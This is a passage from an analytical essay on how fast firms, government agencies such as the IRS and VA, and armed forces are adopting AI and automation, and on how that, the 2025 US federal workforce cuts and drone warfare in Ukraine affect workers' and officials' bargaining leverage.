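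AI might also speed up reorganisation. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects a firm's databases, turn old manuals into instructions for other agents, and test the result. Data and cost should therefore become smaller obstacles as models improve. Liability will not shrink in the same way, because it depends on courts and legislatures. Firms will also probably want a record of reliable performance before they dismiss the people who check the AI's work. If a firm requires two years of records, a more capable model will not shorten the wait.

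Current evidence suggests that firms will go through the first two stages faster than they did with electricity, though some may take about as long over the third. I don't expect most large employers to need forty years, because much of the equipment is already in place and AI can do part of the reorganising. But even if firms took only ten years, workers in slower industries could keep their leverage for years after others had lost it.

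New firms could shorten the process, because they have no old organisation to change. A start-up can handle insurance claims with AI and a few specialists from its first day, while an established insurer is still merging its databases. If customers can easily switch to the start-up, the established insurer's staff could lose much of their bargaining power even though their employer still needs all of them. A strike would do the insurer great harm by driving customers to the start-up, and the insurer might close, leaving no employer to make concessions to the strikers.

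## How quickly public administrations adopt AI

A benefits agency has no start-up competing for its claimants, so it is under less pressure than an insurer to reorganise around AI. However, a government can order all its agencies to adopt the same tool. By 2026 most large US agencies had given chat assistants to thousands of staff, but systems that decide people's cases were still rare.

### Where officials' leverage comes from

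Officials get much of their leverage from discretion. A benefit rule may allow a late claim if the claimant had a good reason, but a caseworker has to decide whether a lost letter counts. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that such everyday decisions by teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively become government policy. Staff who dislike a policy can use the same discretion to soften it. To replace these officials, AI would have to make judgements that hold up on appeal, often using facts that are not in the file. But a government could use less capable AI if it rewrote the rule to reject every late claim.

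Officials also know things about their systems that nobody has written down. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, reports that staff at FEMA, the disaster agency, found that an AI model for assessing damage using aerial images struggled to distinguish types of dwelling. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known about it. AI could learn a lot from old code, manuals and emails, but it would need staff to explain the rest, and they are unlikely to do that during a walkout.

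Control of payments and records depends more on access than on skill. Germany's central bank could obstruct the Kapp Putsch simply by refusing to release money. Today software sends regular pensions on schedule, so existing payments might continue for weeks after staff walked out, while new claims piled up and nobody corrected mistakes. An AI system that replaced the staff would need permission to approve payments and change records. The few administrators able to grant or cancel that permission would have a great deal of leverage.

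Some decisions are lawful only if a person makes them. German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where another law permits them and the official would have had no discretion. Such a rule applies even if AI is more accurate than an official. Some laws are looser, such as Australia's social security law, which lets the head of the department arrange for computers to make decisions.

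### From a capable model to a working system

Suppose a US agency wants to use a new model to process claims. It first needs money, a contract and often new forms:

| Step | Reported time | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Planning starts 18 months before the financial year | A central technology fund, or a very cheap licence |
| Contract | Can take 2 years to award | An order under an existing government-wide contract |
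| Approval of new forms or surveys | 6–9 months | Using information the agency already has |

The times for budgets and forms come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), and senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave GAO the estimate for contracts. An agency could need four years to complete the three steps one after another, but it can overlap some of them.

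These delays matter more for AI than for most software. An agency had to start planning around April 2025 for the budget year that began in October 2026, so it would have had to request money for a system that did not yet exist. Between October 2025 and July 2026 alone, the best AI agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold.

Faster ways of buying AI also have drawbacks. FEMA used an existing contract to get an AI tool for disaster planning in time, but the contract did not let the agency require the supplier to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool. By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 AI purchases that GAO examined, although GAO did not choose the 13 to be representative.

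Agencies also need security approval before they start using a system. The approval is based on an assessment at one point in time, and a major change can require a new assessment, which is awkward when suppliers update their models every few months. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on AI in small-business programmes, lists a "cumbersome technology authorization process" among the barriers to adoption.

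Old databases slow AI adoption in governments as well as firms. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) describes ageing technology, poor data and limited data sharing as barriers. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use AI itself to gather and organise medical data that vary in format and quality.

Legal review seems to delay agencies less than the rules suggest. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and give people a way to appeal. Yet Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that four of five AI uses reviewed at the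 US tax agency had no documents on testing. The agency promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact systems it was already using.

Appeals can still stop a system after it is in use. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software spread people's annual income evenly over the year and wrongly calculated that many had received too much in benefits. The government eventually had to abandon the scheme and repay the money it had collected. Experienced staff might have spotted the mistake in individual files, but the scheme had removed many of the checks they used to do.

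### An example from veterans' benefits

The VA's Automated Decision Support system, which helps process veterans' disability claims, shows how long even modest automation can take. The VA Office of Inspector General dates the first pilot to December 2021, at an office in Boise, Idaho. The software copied blood pressure readings and medication details from treatment records onto a summary sheet for staff.

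Thirteen months later, the VA had added 56 more diagnostic codes to the project. But in September 2023 it was still using the system at only 16 prototype and pilot sites, which had handled less than 8% of high blood pressure claims nationwide, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023). The inspector general found errors in 27% of the claims it reviewed. VA officials replied that the review had covered a very early version of the system.

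The department also had difficulty buying the technology. Officials told GAO that they had too few technical experts to judge competing suppliers properly. They also said the department's standard contract language on security was out of date, so they had to work on new terms.

By April 2026, more than four years after the Boise pilot, the VA's system was in active use. Government Executive (2026) reported that the time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81, though staffing, overtime and the number of new claims also affect that figure. The VA says the system retrieves information and does not replace trained claims processors. If those processors walked out, the system could still produce summaries, but nobody would be there to decide the claims.

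A current language model could probably have learned to read the medical records in much less time. But it would not have shortened the search for a supplier or the rewriting of the contract, and the VA would still have needed to find out how often the model was wrong.

### How much AI governments use

The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, excluding those at the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. The total grew by 105% in a year according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), but by 69% according to Brookings, because the two sources use different counts for 2024. Part of the increase comes only from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began to include research projects, as it explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the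 Brookings growth rate would be about 50%.

Many of the listed systems were not yet in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 1,040 uses as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as not yet at the pilot stage and 314 as retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818, which is 338 more than the 1,480 in AI Analytics' breakdown. The breakdown's four stages also add up to 338 fewer than the full total, so the higher figure probably includes uses whose stage agencies did not clearly report.

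Very few of these systems decide cases. Only 56 of the 3,611 are classed as benefits processing. Agencies labelled 445 as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal or similarly serious effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact systems, but some of those summarise clinical data or detect unusual computer activity.

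The high-impact label could also miss systems that matter. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision when a person is also involved. An agency could say that a caseworker makes the decisions even if the caseworker approves 99 of every 100 AI recommendations without opening the file.

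Chat assistants have spread much further. In 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest US agencies reported giving 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot. The inventory is a poor measure of this growth because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products instead of listing each use. A chatbot available to thousands of employees may therefore be missing from the inventory, even though a tool for a single laboratory can have its own entry.

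Figures for other countries also show how widely governments use AI better than how much they use it. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 31 of 36 member countries used AI in internal government processes, up from 23 of 33 in the previous survey, and 27 used it in public services. A country counts as a user even if it has only one system. The newer data cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out the United States and Germany.

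Twenty of the 36 countries used generative AI to help officials with work such as drafting and searching. Iceland's public chatbot handles 90% of citizens' correspondence through the government's central portal. It reduces the need for call-centre staff but doesn't decide anyone's case. Estonia, often a leader in digital government, lists almost 170 uses of AI across nearly 60 institutions, or about three each.

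Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* (2026) reports that all 30 UK government departments surveyed used AI, up from 81% a year earlier. But only 30% had told staff in general to use it. The article does not name the organisation behind the survey, so these figures deserve some caution.

Some British officials have adopted AI on their own initiative. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59%, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, at least sometimes used tools that their department had not provided. Such use may save an official time, but it doesn't give the department a system it could rely on in that official's absence.

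### Whether governments are always slower than firms

Governments are usually thought to adopt technology late. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* finds that they trail some private firms in adopting AI, and attributes this to skill shortages, old computer systems, limited data, tight budgets and stricter privacy and transparency requirements.

Simple adoption rates, by contrast, are higher for government. Every UK department in the survey used AI, compared with 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees. But a department with 50,000 staff is far more likely than a firm with 300 to use AI somewhere, so it is fairer to compare individuals. In 2025, 30% of British officials used AI, while 43% of American workers did in early 2026, although the two surveys differ in date and country.

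Governments have sometimes automated whole decisions early. German tax offices have been able to issue some income tax assessments without human involvement since 2017. Tax law tells them what to calculate, and employers send them much of the data in a standard form. OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 government uses, likewise found long-established rules-based systems but little generative AI. (The sample was not representative, and officials may no longer think of older tax software as AI.)

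Governments seem to adopt AI early where the rules are clear and the data are good, and late where staff have to exercise judgement. Officials who apply fixed rules may have lost much of their leverage before chatbots existed. Caseworkers with wide discretion could keep theirs longer than claims handlers at a private insurer, even if both groups use the same model.

### What orders from the top can do

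Central deals can reduce the delay in buying AI. In 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 a year and Gemini for 47 cents. The British government signed agreements with the same three suppliers that year, but departments could not use these agreements to buy the products. According to Hill, none of the suppliers was on the main lists that departments buy from, and purchasing staff were unsure whether they could get the models through existing cloud contracts. Both governments had access to equally capable AI, so the difference in how easily they could buy it came from purchasing rules.

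Giving officials a chatbot does not replace them. In the largest British trial, 20,000 officials with Microsoft Copilot reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes, and the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive gain in productivity. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day. A team of 17 would save roughly one person's time, but in small pieces spread across everyone's work. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* reports that the UK National Audit Office warns against assuming that such gains will become savings for the whole organisation.

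A central government can also withdraw AI tools from its agencies. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software. Agencies had listed Claude, Anthropic's model, 25 times in their inventories. A supplier can gain some of the leverage that officials lose, because it can refuse certain uses of its system. It has less leverage if the government can easily switch to a competitor, and cheap deals with several suppliers make switching easier.

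AI could reduce officials' leverage without replacing them, by making quiet resistance easier to detect. The US Administration for Children and Families already uses AI to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, has suggested using AI on policy documents to check that agencies are following the president's intentions. Similar software could compare how long each caseworker spends on a file and flag a sudden slowdown within days. Officials might then be less willing to resist, even if the government still had nobody else to do their work.

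## The 2025 US federal workforce cuts and the claim that AI can replace civil servants

The US government lost more than a tenth of its civilian staff in 2025, before its agencies had AI that could do most of the work. Some people involved in the cuts said AI would make up for the lost staff. If it has, the remaining officials have lost much of their leverage. Otherwise, something other than AI must explain why the government could push out so many people it still needed.

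### How many people left, and how

According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), 377,722 people left 22 large agencies in 2025 and 127,360 joined. The agencies' combined workforce fell from 2.27 million to 2.01 million, a net loss of nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3%. (That figure also reflects a few thousand people who moved between paid and unpaid status.)

| How people left | Number | Share of departures |
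|---|---|---|
| Other resignations and retirements | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Dismissal, or the end of a temporary appointment | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Early retirement because of layoffs or reorganisation | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during a probationary period | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Formal layoff | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Resignation or retirement to avoid dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% |
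| Transfer, death and other reasons | 11,252 | 3.0% |

In late January 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, offered most federal employees deferred resignation, which gave them months of paid leave before they left if they agreed to resign. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, counted 92% of the year's departures as voluntary, but former employees quoted in Government Executive's *OPM says 92% of fed departures this year were voluntary* (2025) said they had left under significant pressure. Both descriptions could be accurate, because someone may formally resign out of fear of being laid off.

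The cuts varied widely by agency. The Department of Education lost 45.6% of its staff and the Treasury 26.1%, while the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost only 0.9%. The foreign aid agency USAID, which is not among the 22, shrank from 4,895 employees to 258.

By June 2026, agencies had refilled some of the posts, hiring 20,557 people into the same occupations and parts of agencies as staff who had taken deferred resignation, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The replacement gap* (2026). The new hires started 1.4 pay grades lower on average. MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* adds that 63% of them had never worked for the federal government, and that agencies hired 8,642 people before the experienced staff in similar jobs had left.

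OPM replied in *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* that 139,928 people had taken the offer, so the matches covered only 14.7% of them. It also argued that the true number of replacements is probably lower because the occupational categories are so broad, and that a workforce with 44% of its employees over 50 needs new people.

Agencies did not reverse most of the cuts, as OPM says, but this is weak evidence that nobody needed the work, since a hiring freeze was still in force. Kupor conceded that the resignations had gone too far in some cases, though he said these were not the norm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Says Resignations Cut Too Deep for Some Agencies*.

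### Who said AI could do the work

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk effectively led, pressed agencies to cut staff and use AI. In February 2025 Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who had just taken charge of technology services at the General Services Administration (GSA), told staff that the agency would follow an "AI-first" strategy, with AI agents helping to write software. Shedd had authority over his own service, which builds websites and shared tools, but not over how the tax agency handled returns.

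GSA's first product for its staff was much more modest than the strategy. In March it gave about 1,500 employees a chatbot called GSAi for drafting emails, summarising text and writing code. One of them called it "about as good as an intern" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*). GSA told staff in an internal memo not to enter personal information or unpublished federal material, which would rule out most casework. It had meanwhile dismissed more than 1,000 people and closed 18F, a unit of 90 to 100 technologists who might have helped build something better.

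The most specific claim came from Anthony Jancso, a co-founder of the start-up AccelerateX who had earlier recruited for DOGE. In April 2025, while advertising jobs rather than announcing government policy, he told a chat group of former employees of the software company Palantir that his project had identified more than 300 roles with almost fully standardised work. He said AI agents could free "at least 70k FTEs" (full-time posts) for "higher-impact work" within a year. In the WIRED article *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents*, Haskins and Elliott could not establish who his recruits would work for.

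Jancso gave no method for his estimate. Oren Etzioni, a co-founder of the AI start-up Vercept, told Haskins and Elliott that agents could do some tasks or make staff more efficient, but could not do the jobs of 70,000 people "unless you're using funny math". A federal employee who knew government contracting pointed out that procedures differ widely between agencies, so an agent built for one might not work in another. AI agents have become far more capable since then. But even if Jancso had been right, 70,000 posts would have been little more than a quarter of the year's net loss of staff.

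Officials with authority were less precise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that investing in AI would be more cost-effective than hiring more tax agents. The Tax Policy Center's *What Are The Trump Administration’s Intentions For The IRS’s Modernization?* disputes this, arguing that better detection of unpaid tax achieves little without auditors and collectors to follow it up. Frank Bisignano, who runs both the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration, told Congress that AI would help speed up everything the IRS did. He has had the power to act on that prediction, although his IRS title, chief executive, does not formally exist in the agency's governing structure, as Bogage notes in *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*.

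### The tax agency's 2026 filing season

The IRS offers the best test of these claims because it had to process the country's tax returns after losing about a quarter of its staff. Its workforce had already fallen from 100,000 to about 75,000 when it began introducing AI agents in November 2025, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). The agents went to the chief counsel's office, the appeals office and the service that helps taxpayers in difficulty, not to the units that process returns.

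Bisignano told senators in April that the IRS had achieved "less people and better results". He had some good evidence. The IRS processed 98% of the 177 million returns it received during the filing season, the same share as a year earlier, according to GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026). It paid nine out of ten direct-deposit refunds within 21 days. Bisignano also said that enforcement revenue was up 12%, according to *Less people and better results* (Heckman, 2026). Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, wrote that the agency had "performed better than expected in most respects", according to FedScoop. She had also found that the IRS used to overstaff its call centres so heavily that employees spent up to a third of their hours waiting for the phone to ring.

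A comparison with 2022 also supports defenders of the cuts. *The Internal Revenue Service's Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season* (Tengesdal, 2026) reports that the cuts returned IRS staffing to its October 2021 level. In the 2022 filing season, the IRS took an average of 77 days to process an individual's paper return, and its staff answered 15.5% of the calls routed to them. In 2026, it took 30 days and staff answered 73%. The 2022 figures were unusually bad because the pandemic had left a huge backlog and taxpayers made more than 60 million calls that season, but the comparison still shows that headcount alone does not determine how well the agency performs.

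Most of the good results had little to do with AI. Taxpayers filed 95% of returns electronically, continuing a decades-long shift. The effect of losing staff was easier to see where people still handled paper. Processing an individual paper return took 30 days instead of 16, and an employer's quarterly return took 72 days instead of 45.

IRS officials gave GAO two reasons. The unit that processes returns had 18% fewer staff than a year before, and the agency had lost experienced employees who buy its technology. Without those employees, the IRS did not submit the requirements for software updates on time, so one system could not process the new year's individual paper returns for the first six weeks of 2026, and another could not scan business returns for the entire season.

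The IRS mostly filled the gap with other people. It sent 3.7 million business returns to outside companies for scanning, up from 443,000. It also assigned 977 employees from other divisions, including 337 from IT, to help answer letters, but none finished training in time to help during the filing season. Bisignano said publicly that he felt good about the number of employees he had, but the agency had warned internally that shortages put the season at risk and had obtained special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly, according to a memo that NOTUS obtained.

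The share of answered calls handled by automated systems, nearly all of them voice bots, rose from 34% in 2025 to 41%, mainly because fewer people were answering the phone. The number of calls the systems answered rose only from 4.5 million to 4.8 million, while the number answered by staff fell from 8.9 million to about 6.9 million. (One of GAO's data tables gives 5.7 million for staff, which would make the fall larger.) If staff had answered as many calls as in 2025, the automated share would have been 35%.

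Callers to the main lines waited eight minutes on average instead of three. That average excludes two of the three busiest lines, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. The Partnership for Public Service reports that on the line for people who owe money or pay in instalments, the average wait rose from 26 minutes to 45, and staff answered only 31% of calls. In exchange, the IRS answered more letters and reduced its backlog of correspondence by 11%. Taxpayers made 11% fewer calls, which IRS officials attributed partly to better online tools.

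One IRS tool, FixERS, did replace some human work. It follows the steps an employee would take to correct certain errors on a return, and the IRS has expanded it every year since 2022. By late February it had resolved 51% of the 211,570 returns sent to it, according to *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Employees had to handle the rest, in some cases because the tool lacked access to the whole return. A better model might not help with those returns until the IRS gives it the missing data.

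By October 2026, Bisignano was promoting an "AI-first IRS", according to Heckman (2026) in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. The agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount was mostly unchanged because others kept leaving. It had evidently not yet found a way to manage without replacing them.

### Veterans' claims and the Agriculture Department

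The VA, which has processed disability claims much faster since early 2025, kept more of its people than the IRS did. It lost 56,148 employees in 2025 but hired 28,732, so its workforce shrank by only 7.3%. In July 2026, VA officials assured Congress that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat, said some employees had found that the technology produced incorrect information.

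The Agriculture Department, which lost 17.7% of its staff, has come closer to removing people from the process. Rudolf Rojas, its IT programme manager and security lead, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

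Rojas's remark is limited evidence because he was one official, talking mainly about IT and security rather than decisions on farmers' payments. He would let agents run unsupervised only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a good system for managing risk. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, which is part of Homeland Security, argued for keeping humans involved. Homeland Security had barely shrunk. Two speakers cannot establish a pattern, but Rojas was unusually frank in saying that human review should be dropped because the department could no longer afford staff to check the AI's work. He did not claim that the AI had become reliable enough to go unchecked.

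### What the cuts saved

Defenders of the cuts can argue for them without appealing to AI. Kupor (2025), in *What They Got Wrong About the Deferred Resignation Program*, estimates that deferred resignation will save more than $20 billion a year. That is about $143,000 for each person who took the offer, which is plausible for pay and benefits. Critics emphasise the cost of paying people not to work, which the campaign group Public Citizen puts at $11.1 billion to $15.1 billion. If both estimates are right, the savings would cover that cost in seven to nine months, which supports Kupor's argument that a one-off cost is a poor objection to a permanent saving.

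The saving may not be permanent. If agencies refill 14.7% of the posts at similar pay, it falls to about $17 billion a year, and spending on contractors would reduce it further. Lost tax revenue could matter far more. According to Heckman, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, estimates the revenue lost through IRS cuts at $861 billion. That total presumably covers many years, and it includes the effect of smaller budgets as well as staff departures. The 12% rise in enforcement revenue is evidence against such a loss, but because audits can take a long time, some of that money may come from work that staff did before they left.

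Kupor also argues that the government could not have reshaped its workforce by ordinary means. In the year before the cuts, it removed fewer than 6,000 of its 2.4 million employees for poor performance or misconduct, and more than 1,500 government lawyers reviewed claims from people contesting their removal. The rules that make removal difficult are a serious problem for a manager with an incompetent subordinate, but they also protect a competent official who tells a minister that an order is illegal.

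### What weakened officials

AI seems to have contributed very little to officials' loss of leverage in 2025. When people left the IRS, contractors and reassigned colleagues took over some of their work, and taxpayers waited longer for the rest.

In some agencies, the government no longer wanted the work done. When USAID's staff fell by 95%, no AI system took over its programmes, because the administration was shutting the agency down. Emerson's account of dependence implies that aid workers could gain no leverage by threatening to stop work the government was ending anyway, whereas border guards kept theirs.

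The departures had mixed effects on civil servants' leverage. Resigning withdraws a worker's labor, but a person can do it only once, and it puts no pressure on an employer who is paying people to leave. Those most opposed to the administration may have been among the first to go, which would make joint refusals by the remaining staff less likely. But some who stayed became harder to replace. If losing a group of technology buyers could keep a scanning system out of use for a whole filing season, the IRS presumably now depends heavily on the few buyers who remain.

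The administration also removed much of the legal protection that made it safer for officials to object. In March 2025 President Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at most large agencies, under a law that allows exceptions for national security work. Unions estimated that the order affected about a million employees. They sued, arguing that it covered many people who did no national security work and punished unions for opposing the president. Two district judges blocked parts of the order, but appeals courts let the government enforce it while the cases continued. The VA and other agencies then cancelled their union contracts. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted to restore bargaining rights, but the change could not become law without the Senate. By July 2026 unions were also suing over the Defense Department's union contracts, claiming that Defense Secretary Pete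 Hegseth's instruction to end them violated the president's own order.

Federal employees already had no legal right to strike, and air traffic controllers who defied the ban in 1981 lost their jobs. Their contracts mattered because they gave staff a way to challenge discipline, often before an outside arbitrator. Without that protection, a caseworker who insists on checking every file in full takes a bigger risk.

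New employees also lost protection. An April 2025 order requires agencies to certify that a probationary employee should stay, and allows them to consider whether the employee advances the organisation's goals as well as how well they work. Agencies no longer have to explain what was wrong with a dismissed employee's performance or conduct. As of June 2026, when GAO published *Federal Workforce* (2026), dismissed probationers had no right of appeal because OPM had proposed new appeal rules but not finalised them. Under the proposed rules, appeals would go to OPM, whose director the president appoints, instead of to an independent board.

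Courts and Congress stopped some of the cuts. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the administration sent layoff notices to thousands of employees. A federal court paused the layoffs, and Congress then cancelled them and barred new ones until the end of January. In September 2026 the administration withdrew the underlying policy in a settlement with unions (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*). These victories relied on what Schmalz and colleagues call institutional power. They protected people from formal layoffs, which caused only 1.7% of the year's departures, but could do little about resignations.

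I think the loss of job protections and union contracts weakened officials most, because it affected many more people than the departures did, including those whose work remained essential. These essential officials could still do as much damage by refusing as before, but refusing had become more dangerous for each of them. The bargaining order also came eight months before the IRS introduced its first AI agents, so a government can evidently weaken its staff without having AI to replace them.

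### Whether cutting first creates dependence on AI

Cuts made before AI is ready could still make officials replaceable later. Suppose a benefits agency handles 1,000 claims a day, like the insurer in the earlier example, and a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a claim by hand or 10 to check an AI draft. With eight-hour days, the agency needs 63 caseworkers to decide every claim by hand and 21 to check every draft. If it cuts its staff to 40, it must either use AI or let claims pile up, but it still has enough people to check every draft. If it cuts its staff to 15, it can check only 720 drafts a day, and the other 280 must wait or go out unchecked. The agency could not then stop using AI without hiring and training dozens of people.

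The IRS has deliberately moved toward relying on modernization to operate with fewer staff. In a budget request that proposed losing a net 4,000 more staff, it wrote that "Without modernization, the IRS would be unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount", according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). Rebuilding the workforce would be slow, because staff who answer calls and letters need about 16 weeks to train fully, and in 2026 the approval to hire them came four months later than usual.

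But the cuts also removed people the IRS needs in order to introduce AI. The agency has lost about 40% of its IT staff, and by May 2025 one of its two main AI units had lost 63 employees who supported that work. GAO warned that the resulting skill gaps increase the risk that the agency's AI projects will fail. Danny Werfel, a former IRS commissioner, told Thomson Reuters that new technology needs testing, and that the agency had lost many of the people who "know where the potholes are". The agency's main tax systems still include more than 15 million lines of COBOL, a programming language that fewer and fewer programmers know well. Current models can probably read that code better than most new recruits could, but somebody still has to recognise when a system converted from COBOL calculates the wrong tax.

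An understaffed agency can also hire contractors, rehire former employees, lower its targets or let the public wait, and the IRS did all of these before it relied much on AI. Contractors' employees can refuse to work too, so the first three years of such a policy might only move leverage from officials to suppliers. The danger for officials comes later, if AI becomes good enough to fill the vacancies before the government hires people for them. The government would then not have to dismiss anyone, so a union would have no layoffs to challenge in court.

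## How quickly armed forces replace soldiers with machines

Ukraine's army has used drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers, much as an understaffed agency might fill vacancies with AI. Within about four years, machines took over a large part of the fighting, although they still need many people to operate and support them. Drones have taken over much less of the work of police and palace guards.

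### Three kinds of military leverage

A state at war needs recruits, who can dodge the draft or desert. A government facing unrest needs troops and police who will use force against their fellow citizens. Rulers also need the loyalty of officers, who command enough armed people to overthrow them.

| What people can withhold | Who can withhold it | What machines would have to do instead |
|---|---|---|
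| Service in a war | Potential recruits and serving troops | Destroy enemy forces and hold ground |
| Force against people at home | Troops and police | Clear crowds, search buildings and make arrests |
| Loyalty to the ruler | Officers | Protect the ruler and carry out orders without officers |

Attack drones can destroy vehicles and kill enemy troops, so an army can hold a front with fewer recruits. But the drones can't search a building or arrest anyone. Officers also still have power over a ruler, because somebody has to command the drone units. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so a drone brigade might be enough too.

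Drones could still make it less effective for soldiers to refuse orders against their own population. Suppose a ruler needs 5,000 troops to keep a crowd out of a city centre. Many will have friends in the crowd, and the ruler can't be sure they will obey. If 200 drone pilots could do the job from a distance, the ruler could pick the 200 most loyal. But this would only work for a ruler willing to kill or injure many people, and somebody would still have to occupy the streets afterwards.

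### How long American weapons take

The US military normally develops a major weapon in stages, which *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* sets out in order:

| Stage | Main work | What marks its end |
|---|---|---|
| Materiel solutions analysis | Comparing ways to meet a military need | Milestone A |
| Technology maturation and risk reduction | Testing the least proven technologies | Milestone B |
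| Engineering and manufacturing development | Designing and testing the whole weapon | Milestone C |
| Production and deployment | Building the weapon and issuing it to units | Full operational capability |

A large programme usually depends on research funds until Milestone C, the decision to begin production, and gets procurement money only after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Congress also generally has to approve the full cost of a usable item in a single year, even if the work takes several years.

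GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, has the latest official figures on how long the Pentagon takes to field new weapons. Among its costliest programmes, the 43 that had reached initial operational capability, when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it, took an average of 132 months from their start. Another 17 that had not yet reached that stage were expected to take an average of 149 months. At that pace, a programme begun in December 2026 would reach its first units in May 2039. GAO expects the average to rise, partly because some programmes have delayed important tests without changing their delivery dates.

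These averages cover submarines, fighter aircraft and nuclear missiles, so they are a poor guide to small drones. The Pentagon has faster routes, including one for urgent needs that should take less than two years and a "middle tier" that should take less than five (Canadian Commercial Corporation, *What are the U.S. DoW acquisition pathways?*). But between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 middle-tier programmes that GAO tracked started with immature technology, and many struggled to deliver anything usable in time. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, moved to full-rate production within five years.

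A faster acquisition route therefore helps most when the machine already works. The Pentagon could buy existing drones quickly, but a robot able to replace an infantry soldier would first need years of development by any route. Most programmes also reported to GAO that they had acquisition workforce problems and were not refilling vacant posts. Staff cuts could delay the machines that might replace other staff, as they did at the IRS.

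### Drones and manpower in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank, expects the country to produce seven million in 2026. The technology changes every few months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*). At that rate, an American programme lasting 12 years would span dozens of generations of these drones. If Russian jamming blocks a radio frequency, engineers in a battalion's own workshop can help its pilots switch to another within hours, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

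Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukrinform's report on the ground forces' drone units, *У Сухопутних військах ЗСУ створили Дронові сили*, gives a lower figure for casualties, up to 80% of hits on enemy troops. Ukrainian officials have reasons to praise their drones, but even the lower figure means that drone pilots now cause most of the casualties.

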